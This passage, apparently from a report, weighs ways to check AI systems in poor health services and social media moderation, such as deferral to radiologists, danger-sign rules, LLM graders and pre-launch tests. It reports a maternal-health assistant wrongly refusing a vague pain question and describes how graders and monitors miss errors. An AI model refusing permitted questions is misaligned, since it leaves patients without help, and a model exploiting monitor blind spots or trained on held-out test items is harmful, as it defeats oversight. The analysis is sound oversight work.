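The researchers, most of them at Google or its AI laboratory DeepMind, tested this on the records of 23,954 people who came to three TB screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Everyone had an X-ray and an Xpert test. Radiologists and five commercial programs had read every image, so the researchers could calculate what would have happened under different rules.

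For three of the five programs, deferral raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a significant loss of sensitivity. A radiologist would have had to read one image in every 2.9 to 3.8, leaving about 66–74% to the software alone. That is roughly 5 to 16 readings for each unnecessary Xpert test avoided. A TB programme with plenty of radiologists and few cartridges might accept that, but most poor countries have the opposite problem. The radiologists also didn't find more people with TB by doing this extra work.

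Deferral didn't help the two best programs. The researchers let CoDoC learn from the test answers to see whether any rule based on the software's confidence could have worked. Even with this unfair advantage, there was almost nothing to gain, because these programs were already much better than the radiologists. A ministry could run the same calculation on its own records before hiring anyone to read deferred cases.

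CoDoC may not need many local cases. When researchers moved breast screening software to an unfamiliar US population, 40 local cases were enough to adjust the deferral rule so that it beat both the software and the radiologists. That is encouraging for small programmes, although nobody has shown that 40 would be enough in a Ugandan clinic.

Like most research on deferral, the study assumed that a radiologist reads a deferred image the same way as any other. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar assumption with 259 US clinicians, who chose treatments for written cases of acute breathing failure. The AI assessed three possible causes, and for some of them the screen showed a notice that the model "defers to you" instead of a prediction.

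Without AI, the clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 31% of the time. When the AI deferred to them, they failed 42% of the time, about as often as when it showed them a wrong prediction (41%). They may have taken a deferral as a sign that nothing was wrong, although they had confirmed beforehand that they understood it was not. Clinicians who had never used such tools in practice seemed most affected, but the study was too small to be sure about subgroups.

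A similar effect would weaken deferral in the triage example. If the reviewer caught 49% of the deferred misses instead of 60%, she would find 59 people at 90% coverage, not 72. Training might help. A service could also mix a few random cases in with the deferred ones without telling her which are which, as supervisors do with TB slides, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test this.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) adds the option of deferring a case and showing the reviewer the AI's advice. In tests on medical images, this did better than ordinary deferral, people alone or AI alone. But the advice could bring back automation bias, so a clinic should test this approach with its own staff.

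### Fewer radiologists per mammogram in Sweden

The best evidence that a programme can safely cut review comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

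*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned to this arrangement or the usual one. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years. These include the cancers that screening missed.

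| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, and a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading work. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, but even the upper end is within the 20% increase that the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate. This is strong evidence that the programme could manage with much less reading and be no worse at finding cancer.

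At least one radiologist still looked at every mammogram in the trial, so it is not evidence for removing the last human reader. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, the trial also took place in one country, with one type of mammography machine and one AI system, and the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. A refugee camp in Chad has no radiologist to read even the low-risk images.

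Sweden had two other advantages. Researchers could follow the women for two years and count the cancers that screening had missed, whereas many poor clinics never learn what happened to a patient they sent home. Sweden also invites women back every 18 months to two years, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, so a woman whose cancer is missed gets another chance to have it found. A man who has one TB X-ray from a truck that visits his district may not get a second chance.

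### Dividing one budget

Suppose the fifty clinics can pay for 147 hours of expert time a year, enough to review 8,840 cases. Under the same assumptions as before, and ignoring any tendency to misjudge deferred cases, the manager could divide the hours like this:

| Use of the 147 hours | Cases deferred | Random spot checks | Missed patients found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot checks only | 0 | 8,840 | 12 |
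| Half each | 4,420 | 4,420 | 52 |
| Deferral only | 8,840 | 0 | 72 |

In the "half each" row, the reviewer takes her spot checks from the people the software clears without deferring. She finds 20 fewer patients than with deferral alone, but the manager learns something about the software's confident mistakes.

Now suppose the clinics buy blood pressure monitors that read low. Some very ill patients then have readings that look healthy, and the software's confident misses rise from 120 to 360. If the reviewer spends half her hours on spot checks, she would find about 11 of these misses in a year instead of four, which should prompt someone to investigate. If she reviews only the cases the software defers to her, she would still find her usual 72 patients, and the manager would have no reason to suspect that another 240 had gone home without care.

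If spot checks let the clinics correct such a fault a year sooner, they would be worth the 20 patients as long as the chance of a fault in any year was more than about one in twelve. The chance seems quite likely to be that high in a new programme whose equipment, patients and software are all changing. A sensible manager might therefore spend most of the hours on spot checks for the first few months, move towards deferral as results come in, and increase spot checks again after each software update or change of equipment.

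## Can software, users or regulators do the checking instead?

Even if the fifty clinics spend all 147 hours on deferred cases, 128 of the 200 missed patients still go home without care. Many services can't afford a reviewer for even that many hours. They could instead use a second program to check the first, or rely on users, local supervisors or a regulator. Each option costs less than a doctor's time but catches only some kinds of error.

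### Danger-sign rules

The simplest automated check is a list of danger signs that always trigger a referral to care, whatever the chatbot would have answered. For example, a pregnant woman who writes that she is bleeding heavily gets an expert-written instruction to go to hospital. Such rules cost almost nothing to run and work at any hour, and a doctor can read and understand them.

Jha and colleagues tested an Indian maternal-health assistant that used such rules and two further checks. Together, these missed few of the most urgent cases but more of those that needed same-day care. They caught a similar share of emergencies in each language, with 86.7% in English, 88.0% in Hindi and 87.0% in Assamese.

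A fixed rule also repeats its author's mistakes. The assistant treats a severe headache with vision changes as a crisis during pregnancy but as a same-day matter after birth. Pre-eclampsia can also begin after birth, so some doctors would want the stricter rule then too.

The assistant also refuses questions outside its subject. Experts checked 13 refusals and disagreed with two, one of which was in response to a vague description of pain that could have been a crisis. It seems safer to use fixed rules only to send people to care, not to turn them away.

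The main drawback of the rules is false alarms. But the assistant sent few emergency replies to real questions, so ordinary messages may trigger far fewer false alarms than the test cases did.

### A second LLM as grader

A service can also have a second LLM grade each answer before the patient sees it, as Jacaranda Health does, with a pass mark of 90%. Jha and colleagues tested how well such a grader agrees with experts. They used Google's Gemini Pro to grade answers by OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, because a model may give its own answers higher grades.

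The first version of the grader agreed with the experts only 68.3% of the time. It marked down answers that included "I don't know", rewarded fluent but unsupported claims, and marked guidance specific to India as wrong. The researchers then gave it the guideline passages that the assistant had used and instructed it to judge whether they supported each claim, which helped considerably.

The improved grader and three experts marked 59 answers from 1 to 3. The grader's correctness marks were within half a point of the experts' average on 81% of the answers. The experts' marks were that close to each other on 78%, so the grader looks as good as an expert.

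The grader does less well on a stricter measure that corrects for agreement by chance. On this scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the grader's agreement with the experts was 0.31, and the experts' agreement with each other was 0.45. Most of the answers were good, so a grader that gave nearly everything a good mark would usually be close to the experts but would be useless for finding the few bad answers. The experts found serious factual problems in only two of the 59 answers, too few to show whether the grader can catch such problems. Jha and colleagues sensibly use the grader to compare versions of the assistant and leave the final judgement on safety to clinicians.

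### When two checkers share a blind spot

Suppose the clinics add an automated checker that normally catches 60% of misses. If its mistakes are independent of the software's, 80 of the software's 200 misses remain. But if it cannot detect half of the 200, it catches 60% of the other 100, and 140 remain. The table shows the results of adding more checkers with the same blind spot.

| Checkers | Misses left if all are independent | Misses left if all are blind to the same half |
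|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 |
| One | 80 | 140 |
| Two | 32 | 116 |
| Three | 13 | 106 |

When checkers share a blind spot, adding more of them cannot bring the total below 100, but it does increase false alarms. If each checker wrongly flags 1% of the 88,200 people whom the software correctly cleared, three checkers would recall about 2,600 people unnecessarily.

Two LLMs may miss the same problems because they learned from similar text, and using a model from a different company only partly solves this. If both wrongly take "snake" in an Amharic post to mean an animal, the second will approve the first one's decision to leave the post up. Both models will also miss whatever the text leaves out, such as chest pain that a man doesn't mention in his message.

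A manager can test the grader by mixing real errors that experts have found with good answers and counting how many of the errors it flags. The errors have to be real because somebody who invents them for a test will probably choose obvious ones. A grader that catches 60% of those might catch only 30% of the real ones, which is the case where 140 misses remain.

### What users can report

Complaints work only if users know a decision was made, can tell that it was wrong and can reach someone with the power to change it. For years, some families in Telangana could not reach such a person. A patient whom TB software wrongly clears can't tell that the result is wrong. His clinic could help a little by listing on his result slip the symptoms that should bring him back even after a clear result.

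Social media users are better placed to catch mistakes. Meta now notifies nearly all users whose posts it restricts under local law, according to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026). Many users have good grounds for complaint. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its enforcement, the share of actions that were correct, at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so about one action in eleven on Facebook was a mistake. This figure is much more useful than the share of all posts wrongly removed, but it is a worldwide average that could hide low precision in one language.

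Users who lose an appeal at Meta can turn to the Oversight Board, which received 558,235 appeals in 2024, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2026). About 17,000 of these (3%) came from sub-Saharan Africa and about 184,000 (33%) from the United States and Canada, although sub-Saharan Africa has about three times as many people. Fewer people there use Meta's platforms, which explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

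The Board issued 65 decisions that year, or one for every 8,600 appeals, so individual users can't rely on it to correct mistakes. It is more useful for fixing bad rules. For example, Meta used to remove more posts over the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", than over any other word. Meta relaxed the rule on the Board's advice, and daily posts containing the word then rose by 19.5% in the Board's sample of widely viewed posts. Meta also audited its slur lists in 22 countries that held elections in 2024. An audit like that could find a mistake such as the disputed definition of "tugeges", which software would otherwise repeat indefinitely.

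Users who lose a whole account may have more trouble. In June 2026 the Board raised "due process concerns" about how Meta disables accounts, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). Even in the European Union, where users can take a dispute to an outside body, platforms rarely hand over the content needed to review a suspension, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). When the Centre could review removals made under rules on restricted goods, it disagreed with the platform in 65% of cases. People mostly appeal when they think they are right, so this isn't an error rate for all removals, but it suggests that an outside reviewer finds many mistakes.

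### Local organisations that report threats

Appeals don't help when software leaves a threat up. For such cases, Meta has a separate channel for local groups it calls trusted partners. These unpaid groups know the language and the politics, and they report death threats, incitement and hacked accounts. In early 2023 there were 465 of them in 122 countries.

Internews' *Safety at Stake* (2023) draws on interviews and surveys with 24 of Meta's partners, including Internews, a non-profit that supports independent media. Meta took between a day and eight months to reply to reports, and sometimes never replied. Partners in Ukraine usually heard back within 24 to 72 hours, while partners in Ethiopia regularly waited weeks or months for replies to similar reports. Every partner interviewed who had used the reporting channel had reported something they believed would cause imminent harm. Two partners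 had stopped reporting because of the poor response.

Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel* (2025) gives a much better picture:

| | April–June 2022 | April–June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of content reported | over 11,800 | over 49,200 |
| Median time to a final response | 1.02 days | 0.87 days |
| Cases resolved within five days | 69% | 81% |

Both accounts could be accurate. A median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and the 24 partners were ones Internews already knew, not a random sample. But even in 2024, almost a fifth of cases took more than five days. Meta breaks the figures down only by continent, so they don't show whether Ethiopia's partners now get the service that Ukraine's did.

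A correct report can be useless if the platform responds too late. In May 2023 a user posted a video from Haiti in which people tried to break into a police cell and someone called for a lynching. A partner reported it 11 days later, and Meta took eight more days to remove it. Meta's speed in Ukraine shows that it can answer reports quickly when it assigns enough people, but its staff cuts may make that harder.

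### Community Notes in a country at war

Meta also lets users add context to misleading posts through Community Notes. A contributor writes a note with a link to a source, and others rate it. Meta publishes the note only if enough people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Community Notes has replaced Meta's professional fact-checking programme in the United States, and Meta plans to extend it to other countries.

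In March 2026 the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* advised Meta not to introduce notes in countries in crisis or protracted conflict, because armed groups could coordinate their ratings to promote propaganda and people without safe internet access could not take part. The Board also wanted Meta to leave out repressive countries until it can show that it protects contributors, including from police requests for their data.

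The algorithm detects divisions only from differences in how contributors rate notes, so the split it finds might be over a football star rather than over what divides the society. If two political camps within an ethnic majority both like a false note about a minority, the algorithm could treat their agreement as consensus. Language is another obstacle, because at the time of the opinion the system worked in only six languages, none of them native to Africa or South Asia.

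Few community notes are published, and those that are often appear late. One study the Board cites found that X, which pioneered the method, published 8.3% of proposed notes, after an average of 26 hours. *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* (Jahangir, 2026) cites a shorter average of 15 hours, by which time a post has typically reached 80% of its audience.

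Meta's Community Notes programme in the United States has grown from about 900 published notes in its first six months to more than 50,000 after a year and a half, with 1.4 million contributors (Mündges 2026, *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*). But the notes often miss posts that professional fact-checkers catch. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis 2026) found a note on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked. On X the figure was 20.5%.

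In June 2026 Meta said it was implementing the Oversight Board's first recommendation "in part" (Meta, *Community Notes PAO*, 2026). In September it announced tests in 16 Latin American countries, including Venezuela and El Salvador (Hutchinson, *Meta expands Community Notes to Latin America*, 2026). The Board replied that its risk factors "certainly exist in some of the countries" and that it had not yet received Meta's criteria for moving a country from testing to a full launch (Oversight Board, 2026). The tests are fairly cautious. The public can't see the notes during this phase, and professional fact-checking continues (Loupia, *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine*, 2026). The risk would be greater if Meta then dropped the fact-checkers, because contributors often cite their work.

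### Supervisors and colleagues

Many community health workers already have a supervisor who visits them and could look at the AI's advice during those visits. Supervision seems to improve care. In 2018 Alexander Rowe and colleagues reviewed 337 studies from low- and middle-income countries. Among professional health workers, training or supervision alone typically improved practice by 10 to 16 percentage points, while technology alone improved it by about one point. Group problem-solving, in which colleagues work through their own clinic's failures, sometimes did better. These studies predate LLMs, and the evidence on less-trained workers was thinner.

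Supervisors tend to improve the parts of the work they can see. In a trial in Mali, Caroline Whidden and colleagues gave supervisors a dashboard of each community health worker's activity to use when giving feedback. The workers made about 40 more home visits a month, but the researchers found no clear improvement in the speed or quality of their care.

If a worker asks a chatbot one question per working day, her supervisor could read a month's answers in about 22 minutes, at a minute each. For 20 workers, she would need a little over seven hours a month. Some programmes could spare that time, but if she read the answers once a month, she would see the average one two weeks late. She could still spot a recurring mistake or send the worker back to a patient, but she would be too late to stop an emergency.

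She can also go along on a visit and examine the patient, a large advantage over a second LLM because she may find swollen legs or high blood pressure that nobody typed into the chatbot. But supervisors may resent unpaid extra work, and workers may be afraid to show them basic questions, as in the ASHABot study. Workers might be more willing to discuss their chats if they could choose which ones to bring to a monthly meeting with colleagues, though they would probably leave out the embarrassing ones.

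### Tests before launch

A regulator or funder can require a chatbot to pass a test before anyone uses it. King (2026), in *An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit*, describes one for a US service that helps people stop smoking:

1. An LLM from a different company than the chatbot's writes at least 100 questions on 25 topics, and experts replace any that seem unrealistic.
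2. The team puts the questions to the chatbot in batches of up to ten, because earlier questions can affect later answers.
3. At least three experts, one or more of whom had no part in building the chatbot, judge whether each answer is harmful, biased or outside its instructions.
4. If the answers don't meet a standard fixed in advance, the team revises the chatbot and repeats the test.

At a minute per answer, this takes the three experts five hours in total, which even a small programme could manage. Setting the standard in advance also makes it harder for an enthusiastic team to talk itself into launching.

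But a test of 100 questions shows little about how a chatbot handles emergencies. If 7% of the questions contain a danger sign, as in the Kenyan text service PROMPTS, the test includes only seven emergencies. A chatbot that handles all seven correctly could still miss up to 35% of emergencies. A test for a health service should therefore include a much larger share of emergencies than its users send. If the chatbot handles 100 emergencies correctly, it could still miss up to about 3%.

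The questions should also come from local people. *Designing Trust*, a guide by the global health non-profit PATH, describes how this was done in Kenya and Nigeria. In Kenya, 145 nurses submitted cases from their work, 51 clinicians answered 5,107 of them (about 100 each), and expert panels evaluated 500 answers from LLMs. In Nigeria, 283 community health extension workers and 66 doctors produced over 9,000 questions and answers in five languages, some with photographs or recordings.

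Few developers could afford this for each product, but a country could do it once and test every product on the same questions. The regulator would have to keep some of the questions secret, since a developer that has seen them can train its model to pass.

### Reports after launch and the power to stop

Incident reports could catch faults that appear after launch. Suppose the software misses 200 cases a year across the fifty clinics, and staff trace one in 20 of them to the software and report it. That makes ten reports a year, but each clinic would average only one every five years and would probably dismiss it as bad luck. A shared register would show ten similar reports about one product. It would need to record the software version to show whether the reports began with an update.

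Experience with reporting side effects of medicines suggests that there would be few reports. Ampadu and colleagues found that 35 African countries had sent 103,499 reports to WHO's global database by September 2015. That was less than 1% of the world total, although Africa had about 16% of the world's people. African patients almost certainly suffered many more side effects than were reported. The Kenyan clinics that use AI Consult also had few safety reports, 12 in almost 40,000 visits.

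A ministry should investigate a cluster of reports, but it can't assume the AI is safe because nobody has reported a problem. It could get more reports by letting staff file them by text message and not punishing those who admit a mistake. Staff are also more likely to keep reporting if somebody replies, as Meta's trusted partners found.

Reports achieve little unless somebody can suspend the system. Kenya showed in 2023 that a lower-income country can do this to a foreign technology company. In May, its data protection office told Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises in return for cryptocurrency, to stop collecting data. The company carried on until the interior ministry suspended it in August. A regulator for medical AI would need to act faster than that, and to know what patients would use while the system was suspended.

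### Withdrawing doctors in stages

A service can also begin with full review and remove it as evidence builds up. Utah announced such a pilot in January 2026 with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. Under the plan, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. The AI can then renew that class by itself, but it still passes uncertain cases to a doctor. The pilot excludes some riskier medicines, such as controlled painkillers.

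If doctors find no mistakes in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, which would mean up to 120 mistakes in every 10,000 renewals that follow. That rate may be tolerable for renewals, because a clinician has already chosen the medicine and the patient has already taken it.

The method works much less well for triage. In the example of the fifty clinics, only 0.23% of the cleared cases are misses, so a batch of 250 would contain no misses 57% of the time. The doctors would then leave, satisfied with the software, and it would go on missing 200 people a year. A longer review would help, as would spot checks that continue after the doctors leave.

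To copy Utah, a poorer country would need reliable records of what each patient takes and who prescribed it. Many patients buy medicines over the counter and have no such record. HIV programmes come closest, because they keep patient registers and already give stable patients several months of pills at a time. The doctors' time is a smaller problem. At three minutes per renewal, checking 250 renewals for each class of medicine would take 12.5 hours per class, or 250 hours for 20 classes.

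The country would also need a rule for bringing the doctors back, for example after a software update or a cluster of incident reports. This could be the hardest part to copy, because if a clinic has let its doctors go, or a donor has stopped paying them, nobody will be available to resume the review.

### Which check suits which failure

The table matches common failures with the substitute most likely to catch them.

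| Failure | Most useful substitute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot overlooks a danger sign that the patient mentioned | Fixed danger-sign rules | Unusual wording, gaps in the rules |
| The chatbot makes a fluent claim that guidelines don't support | Second LLM that has the guidelines | Shared blind spots |
| The patient leaves out an important symptom | Supervisor who joins a visit | Usually too late for an emergency |
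| A platform wrongly removes a post | Notice and appeal | Few appeals from poorer regions |
| A platform leaves a threat up | Trusted partner | Slow or missing replies |
| A misleading post spreads | Professional fact-checkers, with Community Notes where contributors are safe | Delay, few languages |
| A bad rule affects every user | Appeals body that can challenge the rule | Takes few cases |
| The system works badly in one language | Test before launch with local questions | Cost of collecting the questions |
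| Frequent errors on a narrow, well-recorded task | Staged withdrawal of review | Rare errors don't show up in a small batch |
| An update causes new errors | Repeat of the launch test, shared incident register, power to suspend | Few people report |
| The software confidently clears a sick person who has no obvious symptoms | None of these; spot checks that include an examination | Needs qualified staff and many checks |
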